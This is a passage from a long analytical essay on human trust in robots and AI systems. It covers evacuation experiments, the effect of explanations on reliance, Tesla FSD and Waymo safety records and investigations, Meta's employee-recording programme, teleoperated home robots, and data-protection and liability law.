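Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) describes a larger, virtual-reality experiment at the University of California, Merced. It reports that nearly three in five people followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes. A Russian news report, Подмосковье сегодня's *За роботом хоть в огонь*, gives more details of the study, which Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis led and published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. In the experiment, 298 students toured a virtual building with a robot guide that went wrong twice. Then a fire or a shooting began, and for the fire the researchers added a heater and the smell of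 smoke. Of the students who received dangerous directions, 59% followed them, with rates of 69% for a humanlike robot that gestured a lot and 46–49% for less humanlike ones. When the researchers switched the robot off, participants looked for a way out themselves, which suggests that the robot's directions led them into danger.

Whether students followed the robot had more to do with how much they liked it than with how intelligent they thought it was. This indirectly supports the conjecture that an owner may trust a robot too early because it moves like her.

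Virtual reality removes the physical danger, so people might behave differently in it. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this by repeating an earlier robot-guided evacuation in virtual reality, and people's choices of exit closely matched those in the real building. This is good evidence for using virtual reality in such experiments, although the original evacuation was also staged.

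Holbrook's group has found similar behaviour in other settings. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes an experiment in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions, and about two-thirds changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot's abilities were limited and that its advice could be wrong. The advice was in fact random, so the robot's performance gave nobody a good reason to switch. UC Merced also reports that over half of the participants in a simulated evacuation delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

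The effect of a humanlike design is less consistent. Rambler's *Неожиданный эффект* describes four experiments that Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran for her doctorate at Georgia Tech. In the first, people answered questions, saw an AI system's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they found the system, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, which used moral dilemmas, people liked a humanlike voice more but followed a robotic one more. Her explanation is automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. Her systems gave advice, while the Merced robots led people through a building during an emergency, so both results could be right. Together, they mean a designer can't assume that making a robot more likeable will always make people rely on it more.

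### Algorithm aversion and expressive robots

People can also rely on a machine too little. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject a system's advice because they think it is worse than their own judgement, even though it may be better. Suppose an owner breaks one glass in every 100 she loads by hand and her robot breaks one in 200. If she sees the robot break one and goes back to loading by hand, she will break twice as many glasses as the robot would have.

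In the experiment with the robot that was always right, people did not follow all of its advice, perhaps partly out of aversion. But they may just have been unsure how good it was, since they had only 24 buildings to judge it on.

In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) described an experiment they had published in *Science Robotics*. Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. An Israeli news report, סרוגים's *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, explains the procedure. Each person spent about two and a half hours with one of two versions, which a hidden operator controlled from a fixed script. One version made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said things like "uh-huh". The other spoke the same words but hardly moved. Neither made mistakes in the first two sessions. In the third, both gave irrelevant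 answers, interrupted, reasoned badly and kept asking people to repeat themselves.

Once the expressive robot began making mistakes, its influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. Activity also rose in brain areas associated with judging other people's intentions, but the same mistakes by the still robot produced no similar response. The researchers conclude that people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as a breach between people rather than a technical fault. Brain activity is indirect evidence of what people think, but this reaction resembles the feeling of being let down that Baier associated with trust. The reaction doesn't show that the feeling was justified.

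It is sensible to rely less on a robot that has started to reason badly, so the fall in its influence doesn't necessarily show aversion. Comparing the two versions is more informative, because they made the same mistakes in the same words. The difference in how people reacted must therefore come from the robot's manner, so their trust was following something other than reliability.

This result seems to conflict with the evacuations, in which people followed a robot that had just got lost. The difference may be due to timing, because Pepper was still making mistakes when people decided whether to take its advice, and in the 2016 experiment, too, only mistakes during the emergency put people off. The people in the evacuations were also in an unfamiliar building with little time to think, so they may have felt they had no better guide. A person loading a dishwasher is under less pressure and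 knows her own kitchen, so her situation is probably closer to the conversations with Pepper.

### Watching a robot learn

The owner of a learning robot also sees how it acquires its skill. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022), in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, designed a study to find out how this affects trust. The robot has to cut a banana in half, pick the right medicine and pour it onto a plate. Participants see one of four training videos:

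- The robot downloads the skill.
- It learns by trial and error.
- It learns by trial and error while a person presses a green or red button to rate what it does.
- It learns by trial and error, and the video includes clips of a person demonstrating parts of the task.

Everyone then sees the same finished performance, followed by nine tests with a sharp metal knife and drugs with labels such as "morphine". The robot succeeds in about 80% of the tests, and participants can press a red stop button if they feel unsafe or expect it to fail. Because the robot is equally reliable in all four groups, any difference in trust must come from what people saw of its training.

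Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues predicted that people would trust the robot most after seeing someone demonstrate the task. The main finding about training methods in their slides on the results, *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, is instead that the robot seemed less humanlike the more its training involved a person. They also predicted that people would trust the robot less if it was in the room with them, but people viewed it more favourably there than on video. Care partners thought less of the robot's performance on the medicine task than the general public did, perhaps because they know what a wrong dose can do.

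The participants watched someone else teach the robot, so the study doesn't settle how teaching a robot oneself affects trust. An owner who has spent an evening teaching her robot may want to believe that the teaching worked, but she has also seen the failed attempts, which buyers of a finished product never see.

A robot's behaviour during a lesson can mislead its teacher. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020) compared robots that showed different signs of engagement while people taught them a skill. People rated how likely each robot was to master the skill. The average rating was 2.02 for a robot that showed no engagement, and 3.70, 4.40 and 5.73 for three versions that did. The robots had no learning software, so none of them could learn the skill. A maker could therefore raise an owner's expectations just by programming a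 robot to look attentive. The owner would learn more about the robot's ability by watching it load the dishes after the lesson.

### What explanations do to reliance

Experiments often find that explanations increase people's reliance on AI systems without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. A robot that explained each step might therefore not help its owner decide when to step in. In the example with 100 items, the owner might accept 79 of the right steps and 18 of the wrong ones with these explanations. Her under-reliance would fall from 5% to about 1%, but her over-reliance would rise from 75% to 90%.

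Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found a similar increase in reliance. In their simulated emergency, a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. This would save lives if the robot had information about a blocked exit, but would lead to deaths if its directions were wrong.

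Explanations helped more in the experiments with buildings. When the robot had a faulty camera, people who got better explanations made better decisions. The most detailed explanations reported what each of the robot's sensors had detected, which could help someone notice that the camera was missing things. In a second experiment, some robots also explained what they had learned from a wrong recommendation. Participants followed those robots' recommendations more often and made more correct decisions than participants whose robots explained only the decision or nothing.

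The likely difference is whether the explanation contains evidence about the particular error. An owner who is told "The rack is full, so I am putting this on the counter" can look at the rack to check. A confident account of why glasses are safe on the bottom rack may only reassure her. Even so, designers can't assume that measures such as explanations will help. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which such measures improved appropriate reliance, five in which they made it worse and six that found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so less is known about people who have used a system for months, as the owner of a household robot would have.

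Other measures are meant to reduce over-reliance directly. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when the system showed how uncertain it was, when they had to think before seeing an answer, or when the system withheld a direct answer. The effects varied with the task and the person. A household robot could do something similar by asking its owner where she would put a glass before picking it up, though she might soon tire of being asked.

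### Public use and public trust

Many people use AI systems without necessarily trusting them. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. That figure includes both people who followed the advice and people who checked it with a doctor.

Zhou and colleagues measured trust in chatbots in an experiment with 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four groups read cards about the risks of chatbots. The cards covered either general risks or health risks, and only some explained how the risks arise. All participants then looked at sample conversations about problems such as diabetes and loneliness. Among people who hadn't read the cards, those who understood chatbots less trusted them more and felt surer that they could decide when to rely on them.

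The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. On average, they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, though confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among people who dislike analytical thinking. The experiment measured how confident people felt, but not whether they then accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so we can't tell whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

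After reading about the risks, people shifted from chatbots towards ordinary web searches for medical questions, but they still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship, so their preferences also did not simply follow trust. Perhaps factual accuracy matters less to people who want company.

Questionnaires may miss another kind of trust. Zhou and colleagues describe research on "ambient trust" among teenagers, who felt familiar with a chatbot and didn't think about whether it was right. This is very close to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. Such a teenager has to form an opinion to answer a survey question, so her answer may not be good evidence of how she normally uses the chatbot.

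### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Most of this research assumes that people should trust a system exactly as much as its performance warrants. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this goal is too narrow. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI system recommends the left path because it is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust was well placed, since the system was right about the distance, but distance was not all that mattered. She could instead have waited, turned back or called a more experienced hiker.

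Benk and Sokol say that calibrating trust makes sense for "small-world" problems, in which the options, the possible outcomes and the goal are all known. In "large-world" problems some of these are unknown, and there may be no correct answer to measure the system against. A person's goals may also change as she uses the system. For example, an owner may come to like the way her robot stacks bowls after living with it for a year, and she would then be judging the robot by a preference it helped to form.

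They also point out that trusting a system is only one way to deal with uncertainty. They draw on a list by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit that includes following a rule, taking small steps and delegating the decision to someone else. Accepting a machine's recommendation is a way of delegating. An owner who washes all her crystal by hand is following a rule instead, so she doesn't need to know how reliably the robot handles crystal.

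One reply is that calibration only needs a better definition. Guo and colleagues (2024), whom Benk and Sokol discuss, define good reliance using statistical decision theory, which compares a person's decisions with the best ones she could have made. Benk and Sokol answer that this definition requires knowing how much each outcome is worth to her, so it works only once the problem has become a small-world one. They propose judging decisions by how well people framed the problem and chose a strategy, but admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after her head injury, however well she had thought it through.

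Benk and Sokol's objection is narrower than their paper's title suggests, since they accept calibration for well-defined problems. Keeping glasses intact is such a problem, and an owner should want her trust in the robot to depend on how often it breaks them. Deciding what to teach the robot is a less well-defined problem, and even perfectly calibrated trust would not settle it.

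## Observations from the road: cars that learn from human drivers

Companies that train cars on human driving have to decide which human driving to teach. For example, the law in most American states requires a full stop at a stop sign, but many drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll on. A car that copies those drivers will break the law too.

### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

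In October 2020 Tesla gave a limited group of customers a feature called "rolling stop". It was part of a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches and remains responsible. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a car could enter an all-way stop junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first if seven conditions held. For example, the feature had to be on in the car's settings, every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

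Tesla met NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

Tesla's engineers designed the feature that rolled through stop signs. The car did not learn it from recordings of drivers, although it looks like a bad habit picked up from people. The engineers wrote down when the feature applied, so anyone who reads the filing can see exactly when a car would have rolled, and Tesla could remove the behaviour by switching it off. A habit that a neural network has learned from recordings is harder to find and remove.

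Fortune (2023) reported that, a year after disabling the feature, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD, partly because they still did not always come to a complete stop at stop signs.

### Choosing which drivers to copy

Tesla later replaced much of its hand-written code with a learned policy. Version 12 of FSD reached most customers with the software in 2024. Its release notes describe a single neural network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. This seems close to behaviour cloning at very large scale, though Tesla has published few details of the training.

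Walter Isaacson, who followed the project for his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), writes that 95% of drivers creep through stop signs instead of stopping. A biography is weak evidence for a traffic statistic, and the share must vary between junctions. But if the figure is right, only about 50 of every 1,000 Tesla clips of people driving through a junction with a stop sign would show a full stop. A network trained on all 1,000 would learn to roll through, and it would score well on held-back clips for doing so.

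Tesla's solution was to use only recordings of people who had handled a situation well, according to Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project who spoke to Isaacson. Human graders scored the clips, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. If only 50 of 1,000 clips show a full stop, a company that wants its cars to stop fully would have to keep those 50 and discard or outweigh the other 950.

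The graders supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, since nothing in the clips shows that rolling is wrong. The graders' standard may suit many passengers, who often want a calmer ride than they get from their own driving. But "five-star" describes what customers like, which isn't always what the law requires. A passenger in a hurry might give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction.

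Selection can also teach the network the wrong cue. Suppose that 40 of the 50 drivers who stopped did so because another car was crossing. The network could then learn to stop for crossing traffic and ignore the sign, much as de Haan and colleagues' policy learned to brake when the brake light was on. To teach it to stop for the sign, Tesla would need full stops at empty junctions, and only ten of the 1,000 clips show one.

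A household robot's owner could also select demonstrations, for example by deleting the recording in which she put the chopping board in the dishwasher. But she would have to recognise the mistake herself, because she has no graders to point it out.

### The investigation into traffic violations

NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD on 7 October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In most reports, the car entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. In some cases the car seems to have stopped completely at the red light and then set off before it changed. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood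 that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there.

These faults probably have a different origin from rolling stops. People often roll through stop signs but rarely turn into oncoming traffic on purpose, so the network is unlikely to be copying a common habit. The faults look more like failures of reliability than of value fidelity, although NHTSA's documents do not establish the cause.

The investigation also concerns transparency. Tesla classes FSD as a system that needs a fully attentive driver, and NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. Some people who complained said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

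The number of reports quickly rose to 80, of which 62 were complaints from owners, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* compares those 62 complaints with the original 58 incidents, which makes the increase look small because only 44 of the 58 were complaints. However, more complaints don't necessarily mean more violations, because publicity about an investigation encourages people to report.

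Tesla asked for more time to answer NHTSA's questions. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* reported that the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day. The records came from keyword searches, and many had nothing to do with violations. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February 2026. Electrek described the investigation as still running in March, alongside one into crashes in poor visibility and an inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the FSD violations investigation again in October 2026 without reporting an outcome. So late in 2026, the public still had no finding about how often FSD breaks the law or why.

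A petition alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and counts four incidents and no crashes. The agency has until around 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). People often speed past schools, so if the allegation is true, copying human drivers is a more plausible explanation here than it is for driving into oncoming traffic.

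### Why Waymo added to imitation

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, found early that imitation was not enough. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), its researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a policy on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Even with that much data, a policy trained by plain imitation could get stuck or hit other vehicles in simulation, partly because the recordings showed so few drivers recovering from mistakes.

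Bansal and colleagues made three main changes. They altered some recordings so that the car appeared to have drifted off course, and gave the policy a path back. They added penalties to the training score for simulated collisions and for leaving the road. They also hid the car's recent path from the policy in half the training examples, to guard against causal confusion. To check that the policy responded to the right cue, they removed a stop sign from its input in simulation, and the car no longer stopped.

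*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo and Google, adds reinforcement learning to imitation. Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities to train a policy both to resemble the drivers and to earn a reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On the most difficult simulated scenarios, it had over 38% fewer collisions and departures from the road than a policy trained by imitation alone. Imitation produces natural driving in ordinary traffic, which makes up most of the recordings. The recordings contain few dangerous situations, so the reward guides the policy there.

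The two papers describe research systems, so we can't tell from them how much of today's Waymo software comes from imitation. Waymo's safety record comes from a system that combines several methods, so it can't show that copying people is safe by itself.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis, published on 24 September 2026, covers more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injuring pedestrians.

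The 82% corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 at the human rate. That is enough for a fairly firm estimate, but the figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026), an earlier analysis, reports 45 fewer such crashes, which implies about three observed and 48 expected. With only three, chance could easily have shifted the result, and the true reduction might be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. Even an 80% reduction would be a large improvement. By the rule of three, though, 270 million miles without a death would only rule out death rates above about one per 90 million miles, which is not far from the American average.

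Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period, and counts crashes regardless of fault (Waymo, 2026). That baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, careful person, which is the comparison that would matter to someone deciding whether to drive herself. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to compare automated and human driving.

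In at least one comparison, Waymo's advantage was almost as large against drivers of newer cars as against all drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises this comparison, which used insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of new cars with modern safety equipment. So Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars.

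An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), also found a reduction, with 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's 82% reduction is larger, but it is for a different outcome.

Jang's own work raises a problem with counting injuries. About 52% of the driverless cars in his crash data had no passenger, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could get hurt. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving automated cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with people in them, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This correction can't be applied directly to Waymo's 82%, because Jang studied how bad crashes were and not how often they happened. But it suggests that part of the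 reduction in injuries comes from having nobody in the car. This problem affects the pedestrian result less, because pedestrians are outside the car.

Self-driving cars can also have a low crash rate and still regularly break a particular law. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' stop signs were out. Waymo updated its fleet's software in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update. Passing a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody, so these incidents barely affect the crash statistics.

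### What a deployment record leaves open

A record of 270 million miles in traffic includes odd situations that nobody would have thought to test, on a scale no laboratory could have arranged. It can reveal rare failures, show whether a repair still works months later, and allow a comparison with human drivers on the same streets.

However, the software keeps changing. Alvarez reports that Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for one week, it would add about three crashes to the 185 in the record, too few to notice in the total. The 270 million miles show how the fleet has performed over several years, so they support trust in the newest version only if it is no worse than earlier ones.

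Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, limiting them to urban roads that it has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). The company is moving into new cities and introducing a new vehicle. Its existing record is weaker evidence for both, just as a robot's success in one kitchen doesn't guarantee success in another.

Crash records from supervised driving are harder to interpret because they depend on both the software and the driver. Suppose one system would crash every 10,000 miles unsupervised, and its drivers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes. Another would crash every 100,000 miles, and its drivers prevent 90 of every 100. Both would have one crash per million miles under supervision, though the first would crash ten times as often without it. A good record with FSD therefore can't show that the car would be safe unsupervised, and it may encourage drivers to supervise less.

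People can also cause crashes that the software would not have caused. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman in June 2026, local authorities said its driver-assistance system had been on. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reported that federal investigators found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

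Investigators could establish this because they had detailed data from the car. The public usually has much less. Jang notes that only a few operators publish how many miles their driverless cars cover, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. The companies also write the crash descriptions they send to NHTSA. For some crashes, a separate field named a police agency. In 46% of these, the description never mentioned the police, and Jang's software judged from it that the crash was not serious enough to report to them.

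Tesla withholds more information. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes reports in which Tesla blacked out the account of the crash and the software version as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about redacted records.

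In one of the fatal crashes, a Model 3 drove through a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, who was 82 (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the public record does not show whether it was FSD or Autopilot. Without knowing which, nobody outside the company can begin to work out whether the car had learned to treat stop signs as people do.

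## Observations from work and home: who controls the recordings and the copy

Outsiders depend on Tesla to learn what its cars were doing, and people whose behaviour trains a machine often depend on its maker in the same way. The maker stores the recordings, trains the copy and decides who may use it. An owner who trusts a robot because it behaves like her is therefore also trusting its maker with a detailed record of her behaviour.

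### Meta's recording of its employees

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began installing recording software on its US employees' computers. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes the programme, which Meta named the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted to build agents that could do office work on their own, but its models struggled with simple things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

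The recordings were demonstrations, like an owner's dishwasher loads, except that employees made them by doing their ordinary jobs. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote that agents should eventually do most of the work while people direct and review them. He also wanted the agents to learn from the moments when people felt they had to step in. This resembles DAgger and suggests Meta would have kept collecting data from employees after the first agents were working.

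Meta could have paid contractors to make recordings, as robot companies do. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told employees that models learn from watching very smart people, and that Meta's staff were on average considerably more intelligent than such contractors. Unlike a contractor hired to pour coffee for a camera, Meta's employees had not taken a job making recordings. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that Bosworth told them they could not opt out on a work laptop.

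A Meta spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models and never to assess performance. He also said safeguards protected sensitive content, but did not say which content the software would leave out. Managers would have no access to the data, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*.

In May, more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition objecting to the collection and warning that it could lead to breaches and unauthorised disclosure. Some worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the recordings to build their replacements. The fear of being replaced had some basis, since Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from 20 May.

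At the end of May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the programme was more extensive than Meta had first described. It drew data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and messages that people outside the United States sent to American colleagues, although Meta had said it would affect only US employees. One employee analysed the software's log files and concluded that it also collected code changes, web addresses and whatever people copied and pasted, all stored unencrypted. She wrote that this was enough to build "a complete behavioral model" of how someone does their job. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them. Other employees repeated her analysis, which makes it more credible, but no outside body has checked it.

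Meta made some concessions on 2 June. According to *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026), a memo allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. In the memo, Meta still expressed confidence in the privacy protections.

Three weeks later an employee filed a high-priority security report because the collected data was open to everyone at Meta. WIRED reports that 45,000 database tables were exposed. Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026) adds that the data included private conversations and information about people's performance. One employee pointed out that thousands of staff had looked at personal tax and medical information on their work computers. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, saying it had no indication that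 any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. By then the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, a figure NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* credits to the BBC. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, reports that a manager said in July that they had not gone into the latest models, while Bosworth said the same month that they had been more useful than expected. Both could be true, for example if Meta used the recordings only in experiments.

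Nobody has shown that Meta broke its promise about performance reviews. But its promise to protect the data failed within about two months, and employees found out only because a colleague looked. If trust in a machine is really trust in its makers, as some philosophers hold, people need some way to check what the makers do.

### A home robot with a remote operator

A household robot's cameras may record even more than an office computer does. The Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO is meant to do some chores by itself, and for those it can't do, the owner can book a 1X employee who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it remotely. This also gives 1X a demonstration it can use for training.

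Joanna Stern tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal before the launch. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with a 1X employee steering it throughout. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told her that buyers had to accept this arrangement because 1X could not improve the robot without data from their homes.

1X described several controls at the launch. An operator can connect only at times the owner chooses and with her approval. She can mark parts of the home off limits, the software can blur people, and lights on the robot show when someone else is in control. These controls deal mainly with live viewing. An owner who blurs her family still shows the operator her post, her medicines and when she is usually out. She can refuse a session, but then the robot can't do the chores it hasn't learned, and she loses part of what she paid for. Her guests and her cleaner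 don't have the app, and can only ask her to turn the robot off.

Remote operation also makes it harder to tell how good the copy is. Suppose NEO loads the dishwasher ten times without breaking anything, but an operator steered eight of the loads. The owner has seen only two successes by the policy, and by the exact version of the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as 78%. She needs a log that shows whether the operator or the policy was in control at each step. She would also need it if a glass broke, because a careless operator and a faulty policy need different fixes.

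### Consent and limits on use

Consent means little when a person has too much to lose by refusing. During layoffs, an employee may reasonably worry that declining to be recorded will look bad, even if the recording is officially optional. A buyer of a home robot can refuse more freely because she can do without one, but refusing becomes harder once she has paid for it and come to depend on it.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to disclose it. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto said the practice would probably violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

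The GDPR also limits what a company may use personal data for. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued to Paul and Sterling that people wrote their messages to get their work done, and that feeding them into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator, its lead supervisor under EU privacy law, that neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". The tool still collected the messages, even if that was not what Meta wanted it for.

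Ireland's Data Protection Commission does not certify that AI products comply with the law, so its involvement does not amount to approval. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) summarises the regulator's supervision of about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It made recommendations on 59% of AI launches in 2024 and 2025, and 95% of launches went ahead without a delay from the regulator. When Meta announced in 2024 that it would train a language model on its users' personal data, the regulator found that the privacy notices confused people and that the form for objecting was hard to use, which makes a right to refuse less useful.

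For a household robot, the most useful limit would let the owner agree to have her recorded lesson train her own robot without also agreeing to have it improve the general model in everyone else's. She might also want the maker to promise not to sell the recordings or show them to insurers. Such limits would matter even more for the proposed models of patients' wishes, because the patients may no longer be able to object.

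### Correction and deletion

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. This does not help an owner who put her chopping board in the dishwasher by mistake, because the recording is accurate. She needs a way to tell the robot that she made a mistake, which depends more on the robot's design than on data protection. If the robot's policy was trained only on her recordings, she can delete that one and have the policy retrained. If it was trained on recordings from thousands of homes, her correction is one example among many and may not change what the robot does.

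Deleting a recording does not remove its effect on a model the company has already trained. Suppose a policy consisted of a single number, how far from the front of the rack to set a plate, and training made it the average of ten recordings. Nine people set the plate 10 centimetres back and the owner set it 20 back, so the policy uses 11. After the company deletes her recording, the policy still uses 11. The company could undo this by subtracting her share,

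(10 × 11 − 20) / 9 = 10

but only if it still knew that her figure was 20. A neural network contains millions or billions of numbers. Training changes them in small steps, and each step depends on the ones before, so there is no comparable subtraction. The dependable method is to train the model again without her recordings, which is expensive for a large one.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to delete training data with less retraining. The company splits its recordings into parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' answers. If 1,000 recordings are split into 20 equal parts, deleting one means retraining one model on the 49 others in its part, instead of retraining on all 999 that remain. The company should keep each person's recordings in the same part, or a single deletion request could force it to retrain all 20 models.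 But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which matters for robots because demonstrations are already scarce.

To delete one person's recordings, the company also has to know which ones are theirs. Meta told employees that it would separate MCI data from identifying details and therefore could not look it up or delete it for any one person. Removing names is a common way to protect privacy, but it may not have protected people very well here, since a private conversation often reveals who is speaking.

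An owner can't easily check that a company has done what she asked, because she can't trace a robot's habits to particular recordings. Regulators can do more. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete users' photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2024 that authorities may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. Such an order is drastic for a pooled model that thousands of people use, but a copy of one person is much easier to delete because nobody else depends on it.

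### Liability when a copy does damage

If a copy injures someone or breaks something, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will often determine who pays. It covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and replaces a directive from 1985. Under both, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

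| | 1985 directive | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold by itself | Lawyers disputed whether it was a product | Counts as a product |
| Damage to property | Only above €500 | No minimum |
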